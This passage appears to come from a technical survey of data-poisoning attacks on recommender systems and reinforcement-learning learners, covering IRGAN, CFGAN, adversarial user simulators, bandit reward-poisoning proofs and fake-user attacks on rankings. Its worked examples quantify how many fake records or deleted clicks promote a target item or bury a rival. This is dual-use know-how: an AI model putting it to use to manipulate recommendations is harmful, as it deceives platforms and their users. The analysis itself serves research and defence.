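IRGAN's recommendation model scores an item by adding the item's bias term to the product of a user vector and an item vector. When a fake account supplies a positive record for a film, training raises the film's bias, which affects every user. It also moves the film's vector towards the fake account's vector, which affects users with similar histories. A real user's score for the film can therefore rise even though their own records are unchanged.

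Suppose the false records lift Ana's raw score for D from −2 to 1. The generator's reward for picking D, $\log(1+e^f)$, rises from 0.13 to 1.31. What matters for the update is the reward relative to the average, so take a generator that picks films C, E and D equally often:

| Film | Raw score | Reward | Reward minus average, clean log | Reward minus average, poisoned log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 1.31 | +0.60 | +0.21 |
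| E | 0 | 0.69 | −0.02 | −0.41 |
| D | −2, then 1 | 0.13, then 1.31 | −0.58 | +0.21 |

Before the attack, training made D less likely to be picked. Now it promotes D as strongly as C, and E pays for it.

The IRGAN code used $2D-1$ as the reward instead, because a logarithmic reward could make training unstable. For D, this reward goes from −0.76 to +0.46, so the direction of the update still flips. It can never exceed 1, while $\log(1+e^f)$ is about 5 at a raw score of 5 and keeps growing. This limit works a little like YouTube's cap on propensity weights, although Wang and colleagues adopted it for stability and not as a defence.

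If the discriminator has trained to its optimum against a fixed generator, its raw score for an item is the logarithm of the item's share of the logged positives divided by its share of the generator's picks. Raising D's score from −2 to 1 multiplies that ratio by $e^3$, or about 20, so the attacker would have to make D about twenty times as common among the positives of users like Ana. That takes roughly 95 false records if D has five genuine positives there, and roughly 95,000 for a film with 5,000. These figures are rough because a real discriminator does not fit each group of users separately. IRGAN's discriminator had only five numbers per user and item vector on the smaller dataset, so each record affects its scores for many users.

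Adversarial training also limits how much D gains. As the generator picks D more often, D appears more often among the discriminator's negative examples, and its score falls. When D's share of the picks matches its share of the logged positives, the raw score and the reward in the code are both 0. In theory, then, the generator ends up reproducing the poisoned log, picking D at the share the false records gave it. Wang and colleagues note that how, if at all, real training reaches this equilibrium is an open problem.

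For catalogues of more than about 10,000 items, they suggest forcing the generator to draw some of the user's logged positives, since random draws would seldom hit one. This would help an attacker, because it would guarantee that the generator regularly draws the target item when training on a fake account's profile.

### How much the adversarial part contributes

Wang and colleagues tested IRGAN on two sets of film ratings. On MovieLens, 37.5% of its top five recommendations were films that the user had rated five stars in the held-out data, compared with 34.7% for the best competing method. On the much larger Netflix dataset, the figures were 43.4% and 37.9%.

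Deshpande and Khapra (2020), in *Evaluating a Generative Adversarial Framework for Information Retrieval*, tested whether the generator was responsible for IRGAN's gains by removing it and letting a single discriminator pick its own negative examples. This simpler model scored 36.8% on MovieLens, close to IRGAN's 37.5%, and matched IRGAN's better version on web search. In the search and question-answering tasks, IRGAN's generator got worse as training went on. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving the discriminator difficult negative examples, although recommendation was the one task where the full IRGAN stayed slightly ahead. The false positive enters the simpler model in the same way.

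### CFGAN

IRGAN's generator picks single items from a finite catalogue, so it will eventually pick one that the user actually chose. The discriminator then receives the same item once as real and once as generated, which harms learning. CFGAN (2018) avoids this by having the generator produce a vector with a preference between 0 and 1 for every item, which the discriminator judges as a whole.

Ammar Khodja and Boudjeniba (2022), in *Application of WGAN-GP in recommendation and Questioning the relevance of GAN-based approaches*, set out the two loss functions, which training minimises in turn:

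$$J^D = -\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u}\Big[\log D(x_u \mid c_u) + \log\big(1-D(\hat x_u \odot x_u \mid c_u)\big)\Big]$$

$$J^G = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u}\log\big(1-D(\hat x_u \odot x_u \mid c_u)\big)$$

$U$ is a batch of users, $x_u$ is the user's real vector of ones and zeros, and $\hat x_u$ is the generated one. Both networks receive the condition vector $c_u$, which describes the user. The operation $\odot$ multiplies the vectors item by item, which sets the generated values to zero for items the user has not interacted with. If Ben finished films A and C out of four, his real vector is (1, 0, 1, 0), and a generated vector of (0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.7) becomes (0.9, 0, 0.6, 0) before the discriminator receives it.

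The mask allows a generator to match the user's real vector without learning anything. If it outputs 1 for every film, masking turns that output into (1, 0, 1, 0), a perfect match. CFGAN addresses this with two changes, tested separately and together. Zero reconstruction draws a random sample of the items the user has not touched and penalises the generator for any output above zero on them. Partial masking leaves some untouched items unmasked, so the discriminator receives the generator's outputs for them.

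The penalty matters most to an attacker. Ten fake accounts that finish A and D supply ten vectors in which the two films occur together. But each genuine viewer of A who has not seen D supplies a vector in which training pushes D towards zero whenever the random sample includes it. With 990 such viewers, the fake accounts supply only 1% of the vectors that contain A, and training does not give them extra weight, as a small propensity could in the previous section. The penalty holds back genuine new films in the same way.

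### The 2022 reproduction

Pérez Maurera, Ferrari Dacrema and Cremonesi (2022), in *An Evaluation Study of Generative Adversarial Networks for Collaborative Filtering*, found a second loophole. In CFGAN's published experiments, the condition vector was the user's real history, which is also what the generator has to produce. The generator can therefore pass the discriminator's test by copying its input. The discriminator receives the same condition vector, so it can learn merely to check whether the history it is given matches that vector. CFGAN's original description also gave the generator random noise, but the experiments left it out. Without the noise, the model behaves much like an autoencoder, an older kind of network that compresses and reconstructs its input.

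A network that copied its input exactly would be useless for recommendation, because it would score every unseen film at zero. It would also weaken an attack, because copying D from input to output on the fake profiles would not teach the network to recommend D to people who only watched A. In practice, the penalties and the network's limited size prevent perfect copying, so it still learns which films occur together, from both real and fake profiles.

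The obvious fix is to replace the history with a plain user or item number. When Pérez Maurera and colleagues did so, NDCG@20 fell from 0.362 to 0.111 in one version. This accuracy measure runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for correct items near the top of a list of 20. Adding noise barely changed that version's accuracy but cut another's by up to half. The researchers leave open which condition vector would work better.

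They also ran the original code 30 times. On the MovieLens 1M ratings, the average score was 0.4035 against a published 0.4060, so the published result holds up there. The comparison with other methods does not. They tuned CFGAN and a set of simpler recommenders under the same procedure, with 50 trials for each:

| Method | How it works | NDCG@20 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASE R | linear autoencoder | 0.419 | 2 to 25 seconds |
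| SLIM | learned item-to-item weights | 0.412 | 3 to 9 minutes |
| UserKNN | what similar users chose | 0.389 | 2 to 25 seconds |
| CFGAN, best version | adversarial training | 0.380 | 25 to 40 minutes |
| CFGAN, worst version | adversarial training | 0.297 | 25 to 40 minutes |
| Most popular items | same list for everyone | 0.194 | – |

The tuned versions of CFGAN did worse than the original code with its original settings, so 50 trials may have been too few for a model with so many settings. But even the published 0.4060 would rank below the top two. Some versions of CFGAN did recommend a wider range of items than most of the simple methods. Ammar Khodja and Boudjeniba trained an ordinary network with one hidden layer to predict the user's vector without a discriminator, and it also beat CFGAN's published figures on most measures.

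Weak baselines may explain much of the early enthusiasm for adversarial recommenders. Wang and colleagues reported that IRGAN performed much better than BPR, a standard ranking method from 2009. In the CFGAN paper's results, which Ammar Khodja and Boudjeniba reprint, IRGAN performs worse than BPR on both MovieLens datasets. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because *IRGAN* counted only five-star ratings as positive and the later work counted every rating, but a robust advantage should have persisted despite that change. Some later adversarial designs still report gains. *GAN-based Matrix Factorization for Recommender Systems* (2022), which uses an autoencoder as the discriminator, reports better accuracy than both traditional and earlier adversarial methods. Given the CFGAN reproduction, it would take an independent comparison with properly tuned baselines to establish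 whether such gains are real.

### Use today

Research on recommenders based on adversarial networks grew quickly before the field moved to other methods. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Recommender Systems Based on Generative Adversarial Networks*, counted one paper on them at seven leading conferences in 2017, 11 in 2018 and 17 in 2019. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Eval4DiRec*, treat adversarial networks as an early form of generative recommendation whose unstable training and limited variety of output restricted their use at scale. They place current work in diffusion models, which learn to reconstruct data from noise, and language models. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) covers more than 200 papers and has no category for adversarial networks, though *Multi-Objective Recommendation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) found that surveys of the area still commonly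 include them.

None of the deployed systems in the previous section trains its recommender against a discriminator, so poisoning results on IRGAN or CFGAN mostly apply to a kind of model that platforms today are unlikely to run. The newer models also have reproducibility problems. *Eval4DiRec* cites a study of nine diffusion recommenders in which most of the original results could not be fully reproduced and well-tuned simpler methods often did better.

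### Simulators for a policy to practise on

Adversarial training can also build the simulators that fill the gaps in the log. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Adversarial User Model for Reinforcement Learning Based Recommendation System*, start from a log of pages, each with $k$ items and the user's click. They assume that the user picks the item that satisfies them most, with some randomness, and they learn two functions from the log. The user model $\phi$ is the generator and imitates the clicks. The reward function $r$ measures the user's satisfaction with an item given their history, and doubles as the discriminator:

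$$\min_r \max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \frac{R(\phi)}{\eta} - \sum_t r(s_t,a_t^{\text{true}})$$

Here $a_t$ is the simulated click and $a_t^{\text{true}}$ is the logged click. Elsewhere in this account, $a$ is the system's recommendation. $R$ keeps the simulated clicks from becoming too predictable, and $\eta$ sets how strongly. Training $r$ widens the gap between real and simulated clicks, and training $\phi$ narrows it.

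For the standard choice of $R$, negative entropy, Chen and colleagues prove that this adversarial training is equivalent to maximum likelihood. The best reward function is the one that makes the logged clicks most probable when users choose in proportion to $e^{\eta r}$. They used this choice of $R$ for most of their experiments. Any protection against false records would have to come from the adversarial training, which in this case only fits the log as closely as possible.

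The policy then trains on the simulator by Q-learning. There are about eight trillion ways to choose a page of five items from 1,000 candidates, so the policy uses one network per position. The first network chooses the first item, the second chooses the next item given the first, and so on, which takes about 5,000 evaluations.

The simulator was the best or nearly the best at predicting clicks on five of six datasets. On Last.fm it ranked the right song first 24.1% of the time, against 21.4% for the strongest alternative. On a log of online shopping clicks it was well behind, at 52.9% against 61.3%. Policies trained on the simulator reached a simulated click rate of 0.77 on pages of five items, compared with 0.71 for recommending whatever the simulator rated most likely and 0.65 for the strongest policy built on a different user model. Without training on the simulator, the same kind of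 policy needed about 100,000 interactions to catch up. The policies were tested on simulated users because Chen and colleagues could not run an online test. They fitted another user model to 1,000 held-out users and measured the policies against that.

Bai, Guan and Wang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Training for Online Recommendation*, proposed IRecGAN, which uses a separate discriminator to correct the simulator's errors. It works in five stages:

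1. Fit a user model to the logged clicks and purchases by maximum likelihood.
2. Let the user model and the recommendation policy generate whole sessions together.
3. Train a discriminator to distinguish generated sessions from logged ones.
4. Use its score $q$, between 0 and 1, to reward the user model and to scale down the rewards in generated sessions.
5. Train the policy by policy gradient on both logged and generated sessions.

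In the main simulated tests by Bai and colleagues, IRecGAN earned higher rewards than the alternatives in every setting except the one with the largest log of random recommendations. On a real shopping log, each model re-ranked the lists that users had been shown, and IRecGAN placed more clicked items in the top ten than any alternative. Its top-ranked item was right 6.79% of the time, against 6.44% for a similar policy trained on generated sessions without a discriminator, but this difference was smaller than the reported variation in either figure. The user model on its own did better, at 8.55%. Re-ranking also provides little evidence about items that the old system never showed, which were the reason for building a simulator.

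### A false record on its way to the policy

Neither paper injects false data, so this example is inferred from their equations. Suppose users who finished film A have been shown 50 pages, each listing film D and the same four other films. They clicked D on two pages and each of the others on 12. Fake accounts with the same history then receive 50 more of these pages and click D every time.

Because the first simulator fits the log, the attack raises its click probability for D in that state from 4% to 52%. The learned reward for D also rises, from $\ln(2/12) = -1.8$ to $\ln(52/12) = 1.5$ if $\eta$ is 1 and the other four films have a reward of 0. The false clicks therefore increase both how often simulated users choose D and how satisfied they are when they do. Together, these changes raise the average reward from a page with D from slightly below zero to 0.76.

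Training in the simulator then multiplies the error. If the policy shows D on 1,000 simulated pages, it collects about 520 clicks, where real viewers would have given about 40. The attacker had to wait for the service to show D to the fake accounts 50 times, but the policy can show D in the simulator any number of times. Q-learning carries the reward back to earlier recommendations, just as it does with a real log. If the platform fits its test simulator to the same poisoned log, the test will wrongly indicate that promoting D works.

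A fake account may not even need to wait for the system to recommend an item, depending on how the log records what users saw. Several public datasets contain only what people consumed, so Chen and colleagues constructed the sets of items that users were assumed to have seen. For Last.fm, they combined each song a user played with nine others from around the same time. Under that procedure, a fake account that searched for a song and played it would appear in the training data as a user who had been offered all ten songs and chosen that one.

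Kuaishou's reward model, described in the previous section, also sits between the log and the policy. Adversarial simulators date from 2019, but the largest platforms still use learned models of users to train their policies.

### Whether IRecGAN's discriminator would catch it

The discriminator would not detect the false record itself, because IRecGAN gives every logged session a score of 1 without running the discriminator on it. The policy trains directly on those sessions, and its reward at each step is $q(1+3r)$, where $q$ is the score and $r$ is 1 for a purchase and 0 for a click. A fake account's click on D is therefore worth 1 and its purchase is worth 4, the same as a real customer's. Bai and colleagues used ten logged samples for each generated one, so most of the policy's training data is never scored by the discriminator.

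In generated sessions, the discriminator can make matters worse. At its optimum, it scores a session by how common it is in the log compared with how common it is among the generated sessions:

$$q = \frac{P_{\text{log}}}{P_{\text{log}} + P_{\text{generated}}}$$

Suppose the simulator has smoothed over the odd-looking records, so its users click D only 20% of the time, compared with 52% in the poisoned log. The discriminator gives a generated session a score of 0.52/0.72 = 0.72 if the user clicks D and 0.48/1.28 = 0.38 if the user chooses something else. These scores train the simulator to produce more of the false clicks, although its 20% was closer than the log's 52% to the true rate of 4%.

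The discriminator could still limit how far the damage spreads. Suppose the simulator wrongly generalises from these false clicks and makes fans of film B click D 30% of the time. In the log, many genuine pages show fans of B clicking D only 4% of the time. The discriminator then scores a simulated click by one of these fans at 0.04/0.34 = 0.12, and training lowers the simulated click rate. This works only if the log contains enough genuine responses to D from fans of B. The log usually won't have enough for an obscure item, the kind a seller is most likely to want promoted.

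Bai and colleagues also argue mathematically that their method reduces bias. But they measure the simulator's error against the true reward and assume the logged reward is true, so their argument gives no assurance about a log that contains false rewards. Fifty false sessions would make up less than 0.1% of the 65,284 in their training data. A real discriminator is unlikely to reach its optimum on so few records, and might never learn anything specific about them. Its score would then depend on how closely a session resembles ordinary ones, and an attacker can choose ordinary-looking histories.

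## Proofs about how little false feedback can steer a learner

The examples so far followed a given number of false records through training. For simpler learners, researchers have proved how little false feedback is enough to steer them. They usually measure it as attack cost, the total amount by which the attacker changes the rewards. Turning a click (1) into no click (0) adds 1 to the attack cost.

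### Two arms and a million rounds

In a bandit, each choice of arm affects only its own reward. The learner's regret is the reward it loses compared with picking the best arm every time. Good bandit algorithms pick the worse arms more and more rarely, so their regret grows only as fast as $\log T$ over $T$ rounds.

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* proves that an attacker can make a learner choose a target arm in almost all of $T$ rounds, while the total change to the rewards grows only as $\log T$. The attacker leaves the target arm's rewards unchanged and lowers the reward of every other arm until the target looks best. The learner then picks the other arms only about $\log T$ times, and the attacker alters rewards only in those rounds.

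Suppose a news site chooses between two headlines. Readers click headline A half the time and headline D 40% of the time, and the attacker wants D to win. The site uses UCB1, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to each arm's average reward and picks the arm with the highest total. The bonus is larger for arms with few tries and grows slowly over time, so UCB1 never quite gives up on an arm. If an arm's mean reward is $\Delta$ below the best, the expected number of times UCB1 picks it is at most

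$$\frac{8\ln T}{\Delta^2} + 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}$$

The attacker deletes three in five of A's clicks, which cuts A's mean reward from 0.5 to 0.2, or 0.2 below D's. Over a million rounds, the bound allows about 2,770 showings of A. The attacker deletes an average of 0.3 clicks per showing, or about 830 in total. The site shows D in the other 997,000 rounds. Over ten million rounds, the number of deleted clicks rises only to about 970.

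A deeper cut costs more per showing but less overall, because UCB1 gives up on A sooner:

| A's mean reward after the attack | Showings of A allowed by the bound | Attack cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11,060 | 2,210 |
| 0.2 | 2,770 | 830 |
| 0 | 695 | 350 |

The attacker could instead raise D's mean reward to 0.7, which would also put it 0.2 ahead. But that would mean adding 0.3 to the reward in nearly every round, or about 299,000 in total. Lowering a rival's rewards takes far less total change than raising the target's, because a successful attack makes the learner choose the rival rarely and the target often.

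Taking the same fixed amount off every rival's reward works only if that amount exceeds the largest gap between a rival's true mean and the target's, which a real attacker would not know. A cut of 0.05, for example, would leave A at 0.45 and still ahead. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* describes an attack that uses the observed averages instead. Each time the learner picks a rival, the attacker lowers that reward just enough to keep the rival's average below the target's, with a margin for sampling error. The paper proves that, against a version of UCB, the total change to the rewards grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The attack also works against $\epsilon$-greedy, which picks a random arm with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise the arm with the best average, provided that $\epsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$.

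The attacker also needs more false feedback as the number of rivals grows. With 1,000 rivals like A, the UCB1 bound would allow 2.77 million showings of them, more than the million rounds available, so it would guarantee the attacker nothing. The result therefore matters more for a site choosing among a few headlines or banners than for one with millions of videos. The paper also lets the attacker subtract any amount from a reward, whereas a reward based on clicks can't go below zero.

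### Attacking without knowing the algorithm

Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, extend the result to any "no-regret" learner, meaning one whose regret grows more slowly than $T$. They study adversarial bandits, in which rewards can follow any pattern instead of a fixed distribution. The attacker does not know the learner's algorithm and knows only that its regret grows no faster than $T^\alpha$ for some $\alpha$ below 1. Exp3, the classic algorithm for this setting, has $\alpha = 1/2$.

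Their paper uses losses between 0 and 1 in place of rewards. The simplest attack leaves the target arm's loss alone and reports a loss of 1 for every other arm. The proof has four steps:

1. The learner receives only the loss of the arm it picks, so its data are the same as in a world where every other arm really does have a loss of 1.
2. Its regret guarantee therefore holds in that world, with total regret of at most $MT^\alpha$ for some constant $M$.
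3. If the target's loss always stays at least $\rho$ below 1, each pick of another arm adds at least $\rho$ to the regret.
4. The learner can therefore pick other arms at most $MT^\alpha/\rho$ times, and each of these picks costs the attacker at most 1.

For Exp3 over a million rounds, $T^\alpha$ is 1,000. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the attack cost and the number of rounds in which the learner picks other arms are each at most $10{,}000M$. A learner with a better regret rate is easier to attack because it abandons the spoiled arms sooner.

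If the target's own loss sometimes reaches 1, the attacker must also lower it slightly, by an amount that shrinks over time. The cost then grows as $T^{(1+\alpha)/2}$, or $T^{3/4}$ for Exp3. Ma and Zhou prove that the cost of any attack that works regardless of the learner's algorithm must grow at least this fast.

They also show that a learner can be robust in the usual sense and still serve the attacker. Suppose one arm always has a loss of $1 - 1/\sqrt{T}$ and the other, which the attacker promotes, always has a loss of 1. Over a million rounds, the losses are 0.999 and 1, so always picking the worse arm adds only 1,000 to the total, which is within the regret Exp3's guarantee permits even without an attack. An algorithm that keeps its regret low despite false rewards could therefore pick the attacker's arm every time. A seller whose product is almost as good as its rivals' could benefit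 from this, and a platform that monitored only its total clicks would have little reason to notice.

### Poisoning a log that already exists

Bandit attacks need little false feedback because the learner stops collecting evidence about the competing options, whereas a recommender that trains on a fixed log already has that evidence.

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, study a learner that works in two steps. From the log, it estimates the average reward of each action in each state and the probability of each next state. It then computes the policy that would be best if those estimates were correct. The attacker knows the log and the learner's method and may change any reward, but not the states or actions. The goal is to make the learner adopt a target policy $\pi^\dagger$ with the smallest possible change from the original rewards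 $r^0$ to the poisoned rewards $r$:

$$\min_{r,\hat R,Q}\ \lVert r - r^0\rVert$$

subject to, for every state $s$ and action $a$,

$$\hat R(s,a) = \text{average of the poisoned rewards for } (s,a)$$

$$Q(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s' \mid s,a)\,Q(s',\pi^\dagger(s'))$$

$$Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q(s,a) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for } a \ne \pi^\dagger(s)$$

The first constraint reproduces the learner's estimate of the rewards, the second computes the long-term value of each action, and the third makes the target action better than every other action by a margin $\varepsilon$. Computing the best policy normally requires a maximum over actions, as in Q-learning. Because the third constraint already makes the target action the best one, the second can use that action's value instead of the maximum. All the constraints are then linear and the problem is convex, so standard software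 can find the best solution. Ma and colleagues prove that a solution exists for every target policy.

Their smallest example has two states and two actions, staying or moving to the other state. Staying earns 1 and moving earns 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and the log has one record for each action in each state. The attacker wants the learner to move every time, with a margin of 1. The two states have the same future value under the target policy, so the reward for moving must exceed the reward for staying by 1. The smallest change, measured by the sum of squares, swaps the two rewards in each state. This changes each of the four records by 1, so the sum of squares is 4.

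If the log had 1,000 copies of each record, the total change would have to be 4,000. For a fixed log, Ma and colleagues prove that the total change is at most

$$\tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,\Delta N$$

and at least

$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,\Delta\,\min_{s,a} n(s,a)$$

$N$ is the number of records, $n(s,a)$ is the number with state $s$ and action $a$, and $\Delta$ is the largest amount by which the target action falls short of the best alternative on the clean log, including the margin. In the four-record example, the limits are 0.1 and 7.6. If each combination of state and action keeps a fixed share of the records, both limits grow in proportion to the size of the log, whereas the amount of false feedback needed to attack a bandit grows logarithmically. The lower limit depends on the rarest combination, so it gives little protection to a log in which some items hardly appear.

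The method assumes that every action appears at least once in every state. That is reasonable for a small control problem, but a recommender's log has no record of most items for any given history.

### When an attack must be expensive

Poisoning is easier to analyse when a learner estimates each state and action separately, but recommenders describe users and items with shared features, so a record about one item also changes the estimates for others. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this sharing can make an attack require a large amount of poisoning even when the learner has no defence.

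The analysis covers linear Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is the formal model of states, actions and rewards used in reinforcement learning. In the linear case, a vector $\phi(s,a)$ of $d$ features describes each state and action, and the expected reward at step $h$ is a weighted sum of those features, $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_h$. The probabilities of the next state are also linear in the features. The learner plays $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each. The attacker knows the whole process and can replace any reward the learner receives. An instance is attackable if, for any no-regret learner, some attack whose cost grows more slowly than $T$ makes the learner follow the target policy in almost every episode.

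#### The program and its gap

To decide whether an instance is attackable, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues look for false reward weights $\theta^\dagger$ that make the target policy look better than any alternative by the largest possible gap $\epsilon$:

$$\epsilon^* = \max_{\epsilon,\theta^\dagger}\ \epsilon$$

subject to, at every step $h$ and in every state $s$ that the target policy reaches,

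$$Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a) + \epsilon \quad \text{for } a \ne \pi^\dagger(s)$$

$$\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta^\dagger_h = \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top\theta_h$$

$$\lVert\theta^\dagger_h\rVert_2 \le \sqrt d$$

The second constraint keeps the target action's reward unchanged, so the attacker doesn't need to falsify any reward when the learner takes that action. The third limits the size of the false weights. All the constraints are linear or convex quadratic, so standard software can solve this program too. The instance is attackable exactly when $\epsilon^*$ is greater than zero.

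A one-step example with invented films shows what the gap depends on. Each film has two features, how comic and how new it is. The target film D has features (0.8, 0) and an honest reward of 0.4, and its rival A has an honest reward of 0.5.

In the first version, A has features (0.8, 0.6), so it is as comic as D but newer. The true weights are 0.5 for comedy and 1/6 for newness. The attacker can change the weight for newness to −1/3, in effect teaching the learner that viewers dislike new films. This lowers A's reward to 0.2 and leaves D's at 0.4, a gap of 0.2, and the program would find an even larger gap.

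In the second version, A has features (1, 0), so it differs from D only in being more comic. D's reward must stay at 0.4, which fixes the weight for comedy at 0.5 and therefore A's reward at 0.5. The best possible gap is −0.1, so the instance is not attackable.

#### Why a positive gap is enough

After solving the program, the attacker leaves the reward unchanged whenever the learner takes the target action in a state that the target policy reaches. Otherwise the attacker replaces the reward with one computed from the false weights. In the environment the learner sees, each departure from the target policy adds at least $\epsilon^*$ to its regret, so a learner with total regret $R_T$ can depart at most $R_T/\epsilon^*$ times. The attacker changes the reward by a limited amount at each departure, so the total change grows more slowly than $T$. Ma and Zhou use the same argument for bandits.

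The attack is harder when the attacker does not know the features and rewards. For this case, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give a two-stage attack that spends about $\sqrt T$ episodes steering the learner and estimating what the attack needs. Under several further conditions, the total change to the rewards is at most of the order of $d^{3/2}H^{5/2}S\,T^{3/4}$, where $S$ is at least 1. With ten features ($d$), ten steps ($H$) and a million episodes ($T$), that is over 300 million, although changing every reward from 0 to 1 or back would total only 10 million. The bound therefore describes how the total would eventually grow, but does not show that it is small at this size.

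#### Why other instances resist

In the second version of the film example, suppose the attacker reports a reward of 0.2 whenever the learner shows A. The learner uses a single weight for comedy, so these reports lower its estimate for D as well. It still ranks A above D as long as that weight is positive. Honest rewards from D also push the weight back up towards 0.5. To keep D ranked first, the attacker would have to falsify D's rewards too, and a successful attack means the learner shows D almost every time. The amount of falsification would therefore grow in proportion to $T$.

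The general proof is by contradiction and uses LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm that estimates long-term value by linear regression and adds an exploration bonus. Suppose that $\epsilon^*$ is negative but an attack that alters little feedback makes LSVI-UCB follow the target policy in almost every episode. Nearly all the rewards along the target policy's path are then unaltered, so the learner's estimates there approach the true values. Because the learner keeps choosing the target actions, its estimates must rank them at least as high as the alternatives. Those estimates would give a solution to the program with a gap of zero or more, which contradicts a negative $\epsilon^*$. A separate argument covers the case where $\epsilon^*$ is exactly zero.

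Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call these instances intrinsically robust, which sounds stronger than what they prove. An instance is attackable only if every no-regret learner is vulnerable on it, so they only have to find one such learner that resists attack to prove that an instance is not attackable. An attacker might still be able to steer a different learner with little false feedback.

The proof also uses a version of LSVI-UCB with much heavier regularisation than usual. Regularisation pulls the estimates towards zero, and here it grows with the number of states. With 20 states, ten features and ten steps, the sizes in one of the paper's own tests, the data could outweigh the regularisation only after about 6.4 million episodes. A recommender has an enormous number of possible user histories, so we can learn little from the proof about recommenders at any realistic scale.

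The target policy is also stricter than most sellers would need, because the attacker must control the choice in every state the policy reaches, while a seller might be content with more recommendations to some users. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the program to sets of acceptable policies, provided these all reach the same states. An attacker who cannot induce the exact target may then succeed with a nearby policy.

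#### Tests with deep reinforcement learning

Few real problems are linear, so the team used a deep reinforcement learning method called CTRL to learn features that make a task approximately linear. They tested the grid game FrozenLake and three control tasks, and chose a harmful target policy for each. One made a simulated running robot go backwards. They solved the program on the learned features, then attacked the rewards for 20,000 episodes with full knowledge of those features.

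For each task, they collected 100 sets of features that the program classed as attackable and 100 that it classed as robust. They checked whether attack cost grew more slowly over time and whether the learner ended up behaving as the attacker wanted.

| Task | Attackable: cost growth slowed | Attackable: learner adopted the target behaviour | Robust: cost growth did not slow | Robust: learner did not adopt it |
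|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| Half-Cheetah (running robot) | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The program predicted the outcome well, although 7% to 12% of the supposedly robust cases still ended with the behaviour the attacker wanted. The paper's experiments used LSVI-UCB in its originally published form, so they offer some evidence that resistance does not depend on the heavier regularisation in the proof.

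Different training runs of CTRL on the same task produced both attackable and robust features, so robustness in these tests depended on the learned features rather than the task. A recommender that retrains its features every day could in principle become attackable from one day to the next. In a separate test on synthetic problems, the team added noise to the reward weights. At the highest noise level, the classification stayed the same in at least 98% of the clear cases, but in only 60% of cases with a gap between −0.1 and 0.1. Noise in the features could flip the classification even at low levels. A platform would therefore need a good margin and accurate features to use the program as a safety check. The team did not test the program on a recommender.

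### Rewriting rewards and adding accounts

In all these results except the proof by Zeng and colleagues described in the first section, the attacker can rewrite the rewards of real interactions. In the headline example, the attacker deletes 830 clicks by real readers. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* describes an attacker who can tamper with a company's data as it passes from one part of the system to another.

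Fake accounts can only dilute the real responses. If item A has been shown 100 times and clicked 50 times, 150 showings to fake accounts that do not click would lower its average click rate from 0.5 to 0.2. After a million showings with half clicked, the same drop would take 1.5 million fake responses. Fake accounts are therefore most effective when an item is new or the learner has just started.

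Fake accounts also cannot use the low-effort strategy of acting only when a rival appears. The attacker in the proofs intervenes after the learner has picked A, but a fake account has to request a recommendation first, and most of its requests would return D once the attack had begun to work. Real readers would meanwhile keep clicking on A whenever the site showed it. To succeed, the fake accounts would have to push A's average so low at the start that the site hardly ever tried it again.

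### Fake users in a ranking algorithm

Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues (2020) prove in *Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* that this can happen. In their model, an online shop shows each customer a ranked list of $n$ products. A real customer reads down the list, clicks the first acceptable product and stops, but may give up after any rejected one. The shop observes only the click and where the customer stopped. Up to $F$ of the $T$ customers are fake and may click or not click as the attacker chooses. But they respond only to the list they are shown and cannot change anyone else's record, which is much closer to what fake accounts can do in practice.

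#### How the standard algorithm fails

Golrezaei and colleagues prove that a number of fake users proportional to $\log^2 T$ can make UCB lose a number of clicks proportional to $T$. Their example has two products. Every real customer who sees the first product clicks it, and half of those who see the second click that one. Customers look only at the top position, so the ranking problem becomes a two-armed bandit. The seller of the second product sends fake users in two phases, each lasting $2\log^2 T$ customers:

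1. The fake users click nothing, whichever product is on top.
2. They click the second product when it is on top and never click the first.

With natural logarithms and a million customers, each phase has about 382 fake users. If the shop uses UCB1, it shows each product about 191 times in the first phase, and both end the phase with an average of zero. In the second phase, the second product's average rises to about two thirds, then falls towards its true rate of a half as real customers arrive. The first product still has an average of zero. After 191 showings, its bonus is only 0.38 at the millionth customer, so UCB1 does not show it again. The bonus would reach 0.5 only after more than 20 billion customers. The shop loses about 500,000 real clicks because of the 764 fake users.

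Fake clicks on the second product alone would not have worked. After the fake users left, UCB would have kept showing that product to real customers, seen its average fall and tried the first product again. But an underrated product's average can stay too low, because customers don't see the product and so can't correct it. As with the bandit attacks, this attack works mainly by making the better product look worse, but here the attacker withholds clicks instead of deleting them.

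Whether this carries over to a neural recommender depends on how the recommender treats a missing click. In YouTube's policy-gradient system, ignoring a video does not directly lower its probability of being recommended, whether the users are real or fake. Kuaishou's reward model trains on missing responses as well as positive ones, so fake users who ignored a video could lower its predicted reward. This would work only if the video had few genuine responses and the platform showed it to the fake users.

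#### Algorithms that allow for fake users

Golrezaei and colleagues propose two algorithms that compare products in pairs. The first, FAR (Fake-Aware Ranking), needs to know the number of fake users $F$, or at least an upper limit on it. It concludes that product $j$ is better than product $i$ only when

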